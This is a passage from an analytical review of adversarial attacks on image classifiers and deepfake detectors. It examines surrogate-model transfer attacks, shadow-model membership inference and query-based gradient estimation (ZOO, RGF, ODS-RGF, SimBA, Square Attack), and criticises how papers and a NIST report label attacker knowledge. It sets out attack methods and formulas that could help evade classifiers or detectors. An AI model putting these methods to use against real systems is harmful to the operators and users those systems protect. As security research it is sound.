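The starting set is the most doubtful item on the list, because a real attacker would rarely have data so similar to the target's training data. The attacker's 150 pictures came from MNIST's test set, which was drawn from the same collection as the training images. The target had not trained on these pictures, but they matched its training images about as closely as new pictures can.

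Papernot and colleagues saw the problem and repeated the MetaMind attack with 100 digits that they drew on a laptop trackpad and converted to MNIST's format. After six rounds, the surrogate that started from test images classified 81.20% of the remaining MNIST test images correctly, and the one that started from hand-drawn digits classified 67.00% correctly. The share of altered images that MetaMind's model misclassified fell much less, from 84.24% with the first surrogate to 78.72% with the second.

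The hand-drawn set was also a third smaller, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of where the images came from. In a traffic-sign experiment in the same paper, a surrogate that started from 500 images transferred about as well as one that started from 1,000, or better, which suggests that size may not matter much. If the same holds for digits, most of the loss came from the source of the images. Either way the loss was small, and Papernot and colleagues could reasonably conclude that their attack on MetaMind did not depend on images from the target's own collection.

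They did not repeat the check elsewhere. Every run against Amazon and Google, including those behind the 96.19% and 88.94% in the paper's abstract, started from MNIST test images, and the traffic-sign surrogates started from that dataset's own test set. Digits are also an unusually easy case, since anybody can draw a hundred of them in a few minutes. The result doesn't show how well the attack would work if the attacker had to find substitutes for, say, a hospital's X-rays.

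The two MetaMind runs would get different labels under NIST's general definitions, which list access to identically distributed data as a common grey-box assumption. The run that started from test images, which produced the better-known figure of 84.24%, is therefore grey-box, while the run that started from hand-drawn digits fits the black-box label much better.

### Whether any attacker has zero knowledge

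Several recent papers claimed that an attacker can succeed without substantial knowledge of the features, the learning algorithm or the training data. Biggio and Roli replied that every attacker knows something about the target. They argue that the attacker must know the task and also have some idea of which changes to an input will affect the features. Otherwise the target's answers never change, and the attacker learns nothing from the queries.

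The failed experiment with random noise supports them. The attacker could query the target just as freely in that experiment, but the inputs looked nothing like digits, and the surrogates did not learn. The attack worked only when the researchers supplied a few images of digits.

Papernot and colleagues define a "black-box" attacker as one who has no knowledge of the architecture or the training data and sees only the model's output labels. Their attacker fits this definition, and Biggio and Roli themselves call attackers of this kind "black-box". Biggio and Roli's objection adds a caveat, but it would rule out the term only if "black-box" meant that the attacker knows nothing at all, a standard no attack would meet. The objection does count against looser phrases, such as the remark in the paper's introduction that the attack is practical for adversaries with "no knowledge about the model",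 because the attacker who targeted MetaMind knew at least that the model was a neural network.

Papernot and colleagues describe the starting set openly, so they make no false claim about it, but somebody who reads only "black-box" would not guess that it exists. Its importance depends on the task. For digits, the set takes almost no effort to obtain, whereas an attacker who wants to evade a malware detector may have to work hard to learn which features the detector uses.

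### The attack as the standard example

Later authors treated the attack as the standard example of a black-box attack. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) opens its section on black-box attacks with it and describes everything earlier as white-box. This oversimplifies the history, since Papernot and colleagues discuss earlier attacks that used a surrogate trained on separately collected data. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) calls the attack the "substitute blackbox attack" and reports that it fooled all three services more than 80% of the time, which is true of the best run against each service but not of the run that used hand-drawn images.

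In his lecture slides *Adversarial examples (black-box)*, Gong defines a black-box attacker as one without access to the model's parameters. He teaches the substitute-model attack alongside another in which the attacker has some training data and sends no queries. His definition covers both, so it is much broader than the way Papernot and colleagues used the term, since they presented their method as a way to avoid needing such data.

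According to *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018), many researchers also used the attack to show that their defence was robust in a black-box setting. Surviving one attack is weak evidence of that. The same paper introduces another surrogate attack, which it calls grey-box. It reports that this attack succeeded 2 to 3.4 times as often as the attack of Papernot and colleagues against three versions of one defence, with the same amount of distortion.

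An attack that uses less knowledge is sometimes the stronger one. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier on adversarial examples to make it more robust. Gradient-sign examples built directly on this classifier fooled it 10.12% of the time, while those built on a surrogate fooled it 38.54% of the time. The defence had made the classifier's own gradient less useful to an attacker without removing the errors that surrogate-built examples could exploit. An attacker with full knowledge could also have trained a surrogate, so the direct attack did worse because it was a poor method, not because the attacker knew more. A defender who ran only the direct attack would have greatly overestimated the classifier's robustness.

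### NIST's description of the queries

In their section on transfer attacks, Vassilev and colleagues write that Papernot and colleagues trained the surrogate "with score-based queries to the target model". On the same page of their NIST report, they define score-based attackers as those who obtain the model's confidence scores or logits (the raw values from which it computes those scores). They call attackers who see only the final label "decision-based".

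NIST's description is wrong, because in both of the 2016 papers it cites, the attacker receives labels and no scores. The first paper defines the target's answer Õ(x) as the class with the highest probability, without the probability. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, the target returns the label and "**not** the probabilities" (emphasis in the original). The mistake may have arisen because the targets compute probabilities internally, or because Amazon's service offered probabilities, which the researchers did not use.

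NIST's 2024 edition has the same error in the same sentence. NIST's web page for the 2025 guide lists an error in the index of attacks on page x, but not this one on page 15.

The attack needs only labels, so returning labels without confidence scores would not block it. A company that relied on NIST's description might do this and believe that it had blocked the attack.

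## Transfer attacks whose surrogate shares the target's training data

Papernot and colleagues took care to attack a model without its training data, even drawing digits on a trackpad. Many later researchers trained their surrogate on all of the target's training data, but often still called the attack black-box.

### A separately trained copy of the target

An early example comes from a paper about defence, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). The paper used *adversarial training*, which attacks a network throughout its training and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly. Its attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the gradient-sign step many times, bringing any pixel that moves further than ε from its original value back to that limit.

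They then attacked the finished networks with images built on several models. The attacks used an ε of 0.3 on MNIST and an ε of 8, on a scale of 0 to 255, on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The table gives the target's accuracy under the most effective attack from each model, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Model used to build the attack | Label in the paper | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
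|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | – | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| The target itself | White-box | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| A separately trained copy | Black-box | 95.7% | 64.2% |
| A different architecture | Black-box | 95.4% | Not reported |
| A copy without adversarial training | Black-box | Not reported | 85.6% |

The separately trained copy has a great deal in common with the target:

- the training images and their labels;
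- the input format and the ten classes;
- the architecture;
- the training method, including the adversarial training.

The surrogate differs from the target only in its random initialization, and therefore in its final weights. In the notation of Demontis and colleagues, this attacker has (D, X, f, ŵ), which is everything except the target's parameters. The attacker they call black-box also has stand-ins for the data and the learning algorithm.

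Mądry and colleagues state openly that a transfer attacker knows the training data and roughly what the architecture is. They explain in a footnote that they chose near-identical models because these are probably the worst case for the defender. Assuming such a well-informed attacker is sensible in a paper about defence because it makes the result more cautious, but it makes the result look better than it should in a paper that proposes an attack.

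Their description of the attacker is less careful in one respect. They present transfer as a case where the attacker can try chosen inputs on the target but gets no gradients, which describes a query attack. An attacker with a surrogate needs no answers from the target, because the surrogate supplies the gradients.

Further CIFAR-10 tests in the same paper show which kinds of knowledge helped the attacker. Under seven steps of PGD, the defended network's accuracy was 50.0% when the attacker used the network itself and 64.2% with the copy. It was 72.1% with a surrogate that was also adversarially trained but had layers a tenth as wide. With a copy that had the right width but no adversarial training, it was 86.0%, barely below the 87.3% for unaltered images. Knowing the width therefore lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points, and knowing about the defence lowered it by nearly 22. All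 of these surrogates were trained on the target's training images, so the tests don't measure how much having those images helped.

PGD images built on a copy of an undefended network reduced the network's accuracy to 0.0%, while those built directly on the network reduced it to 4.1%. The paper labels the first attack black-box and the second white-box, but the difference between them had no practical importance for this network.

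### The usual test on public datasets

In most tests of transfer, researchers build adversarial examples on one classifier and try them on another that has a different architecture but was trained on the same dataset, either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues point out in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* that this measures how well an attack transfers between architectures when the training data and classes are the same. They suspect that the results overstate how well attacks would transfer for attackers who lack the target's data.

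Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, ask when an attacker would realistically have a model's exact training set but know nothing about the model itself. They expect it to be more common for an attacker to know something about the model but lack its training data, because many companies discuss the types of model they use but rarely release their labelled data. They also call transfer attacks grey-box.

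The training data is an unstated resource in these tests, and probably a valuable one. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) surveyed published attacks in *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* and found that knowledge of the training data or training process can largely make up for not having the model.

### Varying the shared data and classes

Richards and colleagues measured what happens when the attacker has less of the target's data. They split each of four image datasets between a surrogate and a target. Each model learned half of the classes, for example 50 of the 100 in CIFAR-100, and the researchers varied how many classes the two models shared. Within the shared classes, they varied the proportion of images that both models trained on from 0% to 100% in steps of 25%, while keeping the total amount of training data the same.

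The attacker used the target's architecture but sent no queries. The researchers built adversarial examples on the surrogate with up to 1,000 steps of PGD and measured success as the drop in the target's accuracy on the common classes. They ran each combination five times and averaged the results. The table shows the correlation between success and each kind of overlap. A correlation of 1 would mean success rose linearly with overlap, and a negative correlation means it tended to fall.

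| Dataset | Correlation with shared classes | Correlation with shared photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.82 |

Sharing more photographs clearly helped the attacker on the two datasets with 100 classes, but seemed to hurt on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the attacker did better with fewer shared classes. Even where the overall trend was as expected, some combinations had unusually high success rates. On Mini-ImageNet, success was 35% when the surrogate and target shared half the classes and three-quarters of the photographs, higher than for any neighbouring combination. Richards and colleagues have no explanation for these patterns.

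The design may account for some of them. The researchers measured success only on the shared classes, so when the models shared just two, the result depended on that pair. An unusually easy pair could raise the average substantially, even over five runs. This would also help explain why results varied more between runs when fewer classes overlapped. The perturbations were also large, and the pattern might differ for smaller ones. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is usual, the ε of 0.3 was nearly five times the 16/255 common in attacks on photographs.

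Adversarial training also unexpectedly lowered the target's accuracy on altered images when both models used it on Mini-ImageNet, by as much as 5.9 percentage points compared with no defence. The drop grew as the models shared fewer classes. The researchers suggest that adversarial training fits the target to attacks built from its own classes, which prepares it poorly for attacks from a surrogate that has learned different ones.

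This is a problem for an attacker who has only one chance and wants to know beforehand whether the attack will work. The paper proposes a *masked* version of PGD to address it. At each step, the attacker hides a random selection of the surrogate's classes, computes a change to the image, and repeats this 100 times with different selections. The attacker then applies the average change, which can't rely too heavily on any one class that the target may not have. With 250 steps, this takes 25,000 gradient calculations per image (the paper's figure of 250,000 appears to be an error).

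Under the masked attack, success hardly depended on the number of shared classes but rose steadily with the share of common photographs. An attacker can therefore run a single rehearsal with few common classes and no common photographs, and treat the result as a rough minimum. It is rough because the attacker has to rehearse on a stand-in for the target. The masked results also support the suspicion about the usual test, since success was highest when the surrogate was trained on all of the target's photographs.

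### The eight cases of DUMB

Alecci, Conti and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to test the models of large technology companies and realised they had no idea what data to train a surrogate on. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023), they propose describing a transfer attack by whether the surrogate and target match in data source, model architecture and class balance, which gives eight cases.

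| Case | Data source | Architecture | Class balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Same | Same | Same |
| C2 | Same | Same | Different |
| C3 | Same | Different | Same |
| C4 | Same | Different | Different |
| C5 | Different | Same | Same |
| C6 | Different | Same | Different |
| C7 | Different | Different | Same |
| C8 | Different | Different | Different |

To test the cases, the team collected photographs for three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task they made one dataset from Bing's image search and another from Google's. They trained three architectures on each dataset at four levels of class balance, from 50/50 to 20/80. This produced 24 models per task, and they tried each as a surrogate against all 24. They used seven established attacks and six simple alterations, such as blurring the image or covering part of it with a black square.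 In total they ran 12,960 tests of 13 attacks (14 according to the abstract).

Whether the surrogate and target had the same architecture made the biggest difference. The seven established attacks did better in C1, C2, C5 and C6, where the architectures matched, and the researchers describe them as almost unsuccessful where the architectures differed. TI-FGSM, a version of the fast gradient sign method designed to transfer, did best of the seven. On photographs of men and women, it succeeded nearly every time in four of the eight cases.

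Success also varied with the task, and was lowest for bicycles and motorbikes, which the targets classified almost perfectly. The simple alterations beat the established attacks in 79, 81 and 101 of the 336 comparisons for each of the three tasks, mostly when the surrogate and target had different architectures. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture may therefore do better with a simple alteration, such as adding a black square, than with a gradient-based attack.

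Class balance also mattered. When the target had trained on four times as many photographs of women as of men, it was easy to make it mistake a man for a woman and very hard to do the reverse. Many security tasks are similarly unbalanced, since harmful files or messages are usually much rarer than harmless ones. It may therefore be easier for an attacker to pass off a harmful one as harmless than to do the reverse.

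The evidence about data sources is weaker. Alecci and colleagues conclude that making one's own surrogate data can reduce an attack's success, but they support this by comparing surrogates trained on Bing data attacking targets trained on Google data with the reverse. The surrogate and target data come from different sources in both cases, so the comparison cannot show what the attacker loses by not having the target's data. They also report a statistically significant difference for cats and dogs, although they describe the two sets of results for that task as almost the same.

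The models may have had more in common than the eight cases suggest. The team fine-tuned well-known networks by training them further on the new photographs. If the team followed the usual practice, models with the same architecture started from the same published weights, even in C5 and C6. Shared starting weights would make the models' gradients more alike, which could partly explain why architecture mattered so much.

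Alecci and colleagues call C1 the white-box case and say that the attacker can use the target's gradients. This is correct in their tests because they trained only one model for each combination of source, architecture and balance. A surrogate that matches the target on all three is therefore the target itself, and the attacker has its weights.

The definition of C1, however, also covers an attacker who trains a separate model in the same way. In one of the two situations the researchers give for C1, both sides use the best available data and architecture, which would produce similar models with different weights. Mądry and colleagues called an attack from such a copy black-box. A paper that used the DUMB cases could therefore call the same attack white-box.

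This also affects the measured losses, because moving from C1 to any other case removes access to the target's weights as well as changing at least one of the three conditions. A fairer baseline would be a second model trained identically except for the random seed, but the tests don't include one.

### The deepfake detectors

In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) apply the scheme to programs that distinguish genuine face images from AI-altered ones. They kept the classes balanced, which left four cases, and tested five detectors against three attacks. One of the attacks, FPBA, also exploits the frequency patterns that some detectors use. The table gives the attack success rate against detectors without adversarial training.

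| Case | PGD | Fast gradient sign method | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: everything matches | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| C3: different architecture | 89.8% | 56.5% | 59.9% |
| C5: "different dataset" | 65.1% | 48.4% | 45.5% |
| C7: both different | 66.7% | 49.2% | 51.5% |

Every surrogate and target in the experiment was trained on the same public dataset, FaceForensics++, so the experiment doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that an attacker can do serious damage without access to the defender's data distribution. In C5 and C7, only the attacked images come from a different dataset, Celeb-DF-V2. The attacker has the target's training data in all four cases, and also has the target's weights in C5.

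The paper defines C5 as a case in which attacker and defender have different datasets. If "datasets" means training data, as in the DUMB scheme, the description is false, because the paper's own account of the experiment contradicts it. The description might be defensible if the images to be attacked also count as a dataset, since those did change, but the conclusion about the defender's data would still not follow.

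All three attacks succeeded slightly more often in C7, where the surrogate was a different detector, than in C5, where it was the target itself. This suggests that something other than attacker knowledge affected the results, since exact gradients should be at least as useful as approximate ones. The detectors were much less reliable on Celeb-DF-V2 even without an attack, so the fall in attack success from C1 to C5 probably reflects the unfamiliar images rather than anything the attacker lacked.

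The defence results are still useful as a test on unfamiliar images. Adversarial training against all three attacks reduced the average success rate from 85.7% to 1.1% in C1, but on Celeb-DF-V2 it raised the rate in C5 from 53.0% to 59.1%. A company that tested its detector only on images like those in its training set could badly overestimate how well adversarial training protects it.

### Surrogates that match the target's defence

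In CIFAR-10 tests by Mądry and colleagues, knowing whether the target had been adversarially trained seemed to help the attacker. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, found the same on ImageNet with newer attacks and defences. They limited changes to 4/255 and compared ordinary surrogates with adversarially trained (*robust*) ones.

The robust surrogates raised the success rate against robust targets by an average of 6.42 percentage points. The GHOST attack's success rate against Swin-L, a strongly defended classifier, rose from 0.53% to 8.16%. Against an undefended target, ordinary surrogates did better by an average of 35.19 points. Wrongly assuming that the target had a defence would therefore reduce an attacker's success rate far more than wrongly assuming that it had none.

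The largest improvement against Swin-L may overstate the value of knowing about the defence. BASES, an attack that combines several surrogates with queries, rose from 1.26% to 12.55%, but its robust surrogates included Swin-B, a smaller model of the same design that the same researchers had trained with the same kind of defence. The similarity between Swin-B and Swin-L may therefore explain part of the improvement. The GHOST comparison is better controlled because its two surrogates had the same architecture as each other and neither was related to Swin-L.

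All these models were trained on ImageNet, so the attacker shared the target's main source of data. Attacks that count as "black-box" could still have a success rate that was negligible or above 10%, depending on whether the surrogate had the right kind of training.

### When the models have no classes in common

Inkawhich and colleagues went furthest in removing overlap between the two models' training data. They grouped 150 ImageNet classes into 30 broader ones, such as snakes, lizards and big cats, then trained the attacker's model on 15 and the target on the other 15, so the models had no photographs or classes in common. The attacker still tried to make the target choose a *particular* wrong class, which is harder than causing just any error.

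Suppose the attacker wants the target to answer "snake", but the surrogate wasn't trained on that class. The attacker sends the target ordinary photographs from the surrogate's classes and records the answers. If the target often labels lizards as snakes, "lizard" can stand in for "snake". The attacker then alters a photograph until the surrogate's inner layers respond as they would to a lizard, and submits the altered photograph to the target.

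This produced the answer "snake" 56.5% of the time. Using small vehicles to stand in for large ones worked 65.3% of the time, and using a spaniel to obtain either of the target's two dog classes worked 69.2% of the time. The researchers put some of the best results in the usual ImageNet test at about 50%. Other stand-ins rarely worked, with spiders producing "beetle" 5.7% of the time and boats producing "large vehicle" 2.1%. When the researchers divided the classes so that the two sets had less in common, the best result fell to 44.8%.

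A more conventional attack, which changes the surrogate's final answer instead of the responses of its inner layers, never averaged more than 13.8% in the easier test. The loss from removing shared data therefore depends on the attack, and a weak result for one method doesn't show that the target is safe.

The test still favoured the attacker in two ways. Both sets of photographs came from ImageNet, so the same people had collected them in much the same way, and the researchers reported only the pairs of classes with the strongest links. Another test avoided the first problem by using surrogates trained on ImageNet to attack classifiers trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes. The results were mixed, but using mountain tents to obtain the answer "campsite" worked 59.5% of the time.

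The attacker also has to query the target to find the stand-ins. Inkawhich and colleagues assume "a small amount of queries", but for Places365 they used the whole ImageNet validation set, which takes 50,000 queries (50 photographs for each of 1,000 classes). The attacker needs to send these ordinary photographs only once, and some of the pairs are easy to guess. Still, a reader who saw only the phrase "no label space overlap" would not expect the attack to start with that many queries.

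### Targets for which shared data is realistic

One reply to these criticisms is that real attackers can often get the target's data, because many developers train on public datasets or fine-tune published models, and an attacker can download the same files. Alecci and colleagues accept this for tasks with a standard dataset. They suggest that the surrogate and the target might then differ only in architecture, perhaps because the target has to run on limited hardware, or only in the class balance of their training data, because the developer adjusted it to improve accuracy.

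The reply is convincing when a company uses a standard ImageNet classifier unmodified. An attacker who can identify the exact model can do even better by downloading its weights, which makes a surrogate unnecessary. The reply is only half right when a company fine-tunes a published model on its own photographs, because the attacker can start from the same published weights but doesn't have those photographs. The usual ImageNet test doesn't represent this situation, which must be common.

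The assumption of shared training data is much less convincing for organisations that collect their own data and keep it private. Richards and colleagues name medicine, malware detection and biometric recognition. One of their examples is a hospital system that judges a patient's pain from facial expressions. Someone seeking drugs would have a reason to fool the system, but could not query it from outside. They could photograph faces and train a surrogate, but they would not know which categories of pain the hospital used, because medicine classifies pain in several ways. Makers of antivirus software likewise use very different names and definitions for families of malware, and change them as new families appear.

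Most practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues kept their training data from outsiders. Shared data is therefore a reasonable assumption for some targets but a poor default. A researcher who makes this assumption could name the kind of target they mean.

### Shadow models in membership inference

The same assumption appears in research on *membership inference*, in which the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If the model was trained only on records of patients with a certain disease, finding that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

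Later attacks followed the approach that Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. Their attacker can send records to the target and read its confidence scores but cannot access its parameters, a setting they call black-box. The attacker trains several *shadow models* to behave like the target. Because the attacker chose their training data, the attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, and can train another classifier to distinguish the scores of those records from the scores of other records. The attacker then applies this classifier to the target's scores.

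In the main experiments, Shokri and colleagues trained the shadow models on records from the same population as the target's training data, but not on the same records. This gave the attacker a very high-quality D̂, much like the MNIST test images that Papernot and colleagues used to start their surrogate. Because an attacker might not have such records, Shokri and colleagues also tried noisy data and artificial records generated using queries to the target.

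In *ML-Leaks* (2018), Salem, Zhang and colleagues removed the assumptions one at a time. They first replaced the set of shadow models with a single one, which did not need the target's architecture. Next they trained the shadow model on a different dataset. Finally they used no shadow model and guessed that a record was in the training data if the target was very confident about it. The attacks often still worked, probably because many models are more confident about records they have seen, whatever the records contain. The attacker can therefore learn the pattern from unrelated data.

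The strongest attacks have nevertheless returned to using closely matched data. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) attacked language models with up to a billion parameters. They trained many reference models, which serve as shadow models, on text from the same public collection as the target's. In realistic training conditions, the attack scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Few attackers could train so many reference models or match the target's data so closely, so most would probably do worse.

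## Query attacks that use confidence scores and surrogate gradients

An attacker who can query the target for confidence scores doesn't need its training data, because the attacker can use the scores to estimate the gradient that a transfer attacker has to approximate with a surrogate model. Researchers have reduced the number of queries this takes from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred or fewer, partly through better mathematics and partly by giving the attacker surrogate models as well. Papers call the attack black-box whether or not it uses surrogates.

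### Measuring the gradient one value at a time

In ZOO, Chen and colleagues estimate the slope for a single pixel value by raising it a little, lowering it a little and comparing the two scores. Suppose the score is the target's confidence that a photograph shows a cat. If the score is 0.897 with the value raised by 0.01 and 0.903 with it lowered by 0.01, the slope is (0.897 − 0.903) / 0.02 = −0.3, so the attacker should raise the value to make "cat" less likely.

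Comparing f(x) only with the score after raising the value would take about half as many queries, because every estimate could reuse f(x). It would also be less accurate, because the curvature of f adds an error proportional to h. When the attacker moves the value both ways, the curvature affects both scores equally and cancels, leaving an error proportional to h².

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Estimating its full gradient once takes 301,056 queries, two for each value, and an attack may need hundreds of steps. ZOO therefore updates the values in small batches, starting with those that seem to matter most.

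### Random directions

A cheaper method changes all the values at once. The attacker draws a random direction u, measures the slope of the score along it, and repeats this for q directions:

g = (1/q) · Σⱼ [ ( f(x + h·uⱼ) − f(x − h·uⱼ) ) / 2h ] · uⱼ

The faster the score changes along a direction, the more weight that direction gets. If the entries of each u are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of g over many draws approaches the true gradient. Computing g takes 2q queries, however many pixels the image has.

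With ten directions, the estimate is very poor. In 150,528 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between g and the true gradient is typically about √(10/150,528), or 0.008, where 1 means perfect alignment and 0 means a right angle. But the attacker only needs a series of small steps that lower the score on balance, which doesn't require an accurate gradient.

Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, tested an attack of this kind called RGF (random gradient-free) on ImageNet photographs. Using ten directions per estimate and a limit on the total change to the image, it made ResNet50, a standard image classifier, misclassify every image. It took 633 queries on average, about a five-hundredth of the number needed to estimate one full gradient.

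Other attacks do not estimate the gradient. SimBA adds a small pattern to the image or subtracts it, and keeps whichever change lowers the score. The Square Attack does much the same with square patches at random positions. Like ZOO, both attacks need confidence scores.

### The workaround for labels

An attacker who sees only labels can still roughly estimate a gradient. To get a cat photograph labelled "dog", the attacker starts with a photograph that the target already labels "dog" and gradually moves it towards the cat photograph, keeping the label. Near the boundary between the classes, some small random changes flip the label and others do not. The attacker averages the directions that keep the label at "dog" to estimate the gradient.

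Attacks can also work with labels alone, but in tests by Tashiro and colleagues, the label-only attack HopSkipJump needed thousands more queries than SimBA, which uses confidence scores, to reach a similar amount of distortion. SimBA needed 909 queries on average and changed the images by a median distance of 2.95. HopSkipJump's median distance was still 3.50 after 5,000 queries and fell to 1.79 after 10,000.

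### Directions from a surrogate

Most random directions barely affect the target's output, so most queries reveal little. Tashiro and colleagues use a surrogate to find better directions, a method they call output diversified sampling (ODS):

v = ∇ₓ( wᵀs(x) ) / ‖ ∇ₓ( wᵀs(x) ) ‖₂

Here s(x) holds the surrogate's raw outputs, one per class, and w holds a random number between −1 and 1 for each class. If w is positive for "dog" and negative for "cat", v is the change to the pixels that most efficiently raises the surrogate's "dog" output and lowers its "cat" output, weighted by the numbers in w. Dividing by the length of the gradient gives every v the same length.

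ODS-RGF replaces the random directions in RGF with these directions from the surrogate. The target's scores determine how much weight each direction gets, so one that works only on the surrogate does little harm beyond wasting queries.

Tashiro and colleagues tested whether the directions transfer between classifiers by taking them from VGG19 and applying them to ResNet50. The resulting outputs were 0.79 apart on average, compared with 0.07 for random noise of the same size. Surrogates with random weights gave no such benefit.

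ODS-RGF succeeded much more often than RGF, by a margin that depended on the surrogate. In the hardest test, the attacker had to make the target predict a particular wrong class without changing any pixel value by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. RGF succeeded 25.0% of the time. ODS-RGF succeeded 45.7% of the time with VGG19 as its surrogate and 92.0% with ResNet34, a smaller model of the same design as the target. Both surrogates, like the target, were pretrained on ImageNet.

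Tashiro and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can rarely get the target's training data. To test an attack without it, they trained five surrogates on 100 ImageNet classes that did not overlap with the classes in the attack, then used these surrogates to guide SimBA.

| Surrogates used to steer SimBA | Queries, any wrong class | Queries, particular wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 909 | 7,114 |
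| Five, trained on unrelated classes | 491 | 6,925 |
| Four, trained on all of ImageNet | 242 | 3,503 |

When the surrogates were trained on unrelated classes, the attacker kept well over half of the saving in queries if any misclassification counted as success, but almost none of it if the image had to be classified as a particular class. The images still needed smaller changes in both cases. The two sets of surrogates also differed in number and architecture, so the training data may not fully explain why the saving shrank.

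A badly matched surrogate can lower an attack's success rate below what it achieves with no surrogate. Against an adversarially trained target, SimBA succeeded 89.0% of the time without a surrogate, 80.0% with an undefended surrogate, and 98.0% with a surrogate that had similar adversarial training.

### The comparison with the Square Attack

Tashiro and colleagues then compared ODS-RGF, which had four surrogates, with the Square Attack, which had none. They tested both on 300 photographs, limiting either the total change to the image or the change to each pixel value.

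| Limit and goal | Square Attack | ODS-RGF |
|---|---|---|
| Total change, any wrong class | 99.7%, 647 queries | 100.0%, 144 queries |
| Total change, particular wrong class | 96.7%, 11,647 queries | 99.0%, 1,285 queries |
| Change per value, any wrong class | 100.0%, 60 queries | 100.0%, 78 queries |
| Change per value, particular wrong class | 100.0%, 2,317 queries | 97.7%, 1,242 queries |

They disclosed the difference in resources. Their table lists the number of surrogates, and they describe the Square Attack as the best available when surrogates are not allowed.

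The last row also makes ODS-RGF look more efficient than it is, because the reported average of 1,242 queries apparently covers only successful attempts. Each attempt could use up to 60,000 queries, and a success rate of 97.7% means about seven failures. If those seven ran to the limit, they alone would add 1,400 queries to the average, which is more than the reported figure. Counting each failure at 60,000 would raise the average to about 2,600, slightly above the Square Attack's 2,317.

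This last row is the one that Suya and colleagues re-tested, adding Hybrid-Square, their combination of a transfer attack and the Square Attack.

| Attack | What the surrogates do | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No surrogates | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Supply search directions | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | Supply a first attempt | 100% | 117 |

The idea came from *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019), a paper by Suya and three co-authors that predates ODS-RGF. Giving the older attack the same kind of help cut its queries by 95% and made it far outperform the newer attack. The original comparison had measured the combined effect of four surrogates and ODS, so a reader could not tell how much each contributed.

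Query counts for two black-box attacks mean little unless the reader also knows what each attacker already had. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), which introduced BASES, reports successful targeted attacks after three queries on average, but the attacker used an ensemble of 20 surrogate models.

### Limits of the re-test

Suya and colleagues call their re-test a preliminary experiment, and it covers only one of the four comparisons. Tashiro and colleagues had described the two attacks as "comparable" under the per-value limit. They based their stronger claim on the limit on total change, where ODS-RGF used about a ninth as many queries to reach a particular class. The re-test doesn't show whether a hybrid would also win under that limit.

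The comparison also does not show that Square is a better search method than ODS-RGF when both have surrogates, because Hybrid-Square began with a transfer attack and ODS-RGF did not. Tashiro and colleagues had already tried starting ODS-RGF that way in their appendix. The figures for ODS-RGF and the plain Square Attack are identical to those in the original paper, which suggests that Suya and colleagues copied them and ran only the hybrid.

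The result also depends on an unusually successful transfer step. The average of 117 queries is about 5% of 2,317, so if the photographs that failed to transfer needed the usual number of queries, about 95% must have transferred at the first attempt. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, only 3.4% of attempts to reach a particular ImageNet class transferred, even with several surrogates combined. Transfer methods improved greatly between the two papers, but an attacker with weaker surrogates would save far fewer queries with the same strategy.

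It is unclear which surrogates the hybrid used. Suya and colleagues say they followed the original set-up, in which the target was ResNet50. But the appendix they cite for the transfer step lists ResNet-50 among the surrogates for "all of our attacks". If that list applied here, the attacker would have had a model with the same architecture as the target, and perhaps the same weights. The list probably applies to their other experiments, because they also say that the surrogates do not overlap with the targets.

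In *TransferBench*, Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test of attacks that combine several surrogates with a few queries, covering 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Existing methods did not remain effective in harder conditions, such as against robust targets, and using queries to refine the attack brought little or no benefit over transfer alone. In such cases the attack depends almost entirely on the surrogates, so a low query count understates the attacker's resources.

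### Attacks on cloud services

Most researchers run query attacks on a copy of the target on their own machine, which can give the attacker resources that no paper mentions. In *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2025) argue that this makes published success rates too high. Their longer paper, *Distributed Black-box Attack* (2022), describes the mistakes in detail.

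Researchers often make the mistake of adding the perturbation directly to raw pixel values, even though services such as Google Cloud Vision accept JPEG files, and JPEG compression can erase part of a subtle perturbation. Some attacks also send images that a real service would not accept. Bandits, for example, does not keep pixel values between 0 and 255 while estimating gradients.

The third mistake is to alter the image after resizing it for the classifier. This assumes that the attacker knows the classifier's input size and can bypass the service's own resizing. It also makes the search much easier, because a photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has 3 million values, about 20 times as many as the 224 by 224 version. Simple bilinear resizing blends only the four nearest pixels into each new one, so about four-fifths of the original pixels would have no effect on the result, and the attacker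 would learn nothing about the gradient from queries that test them.

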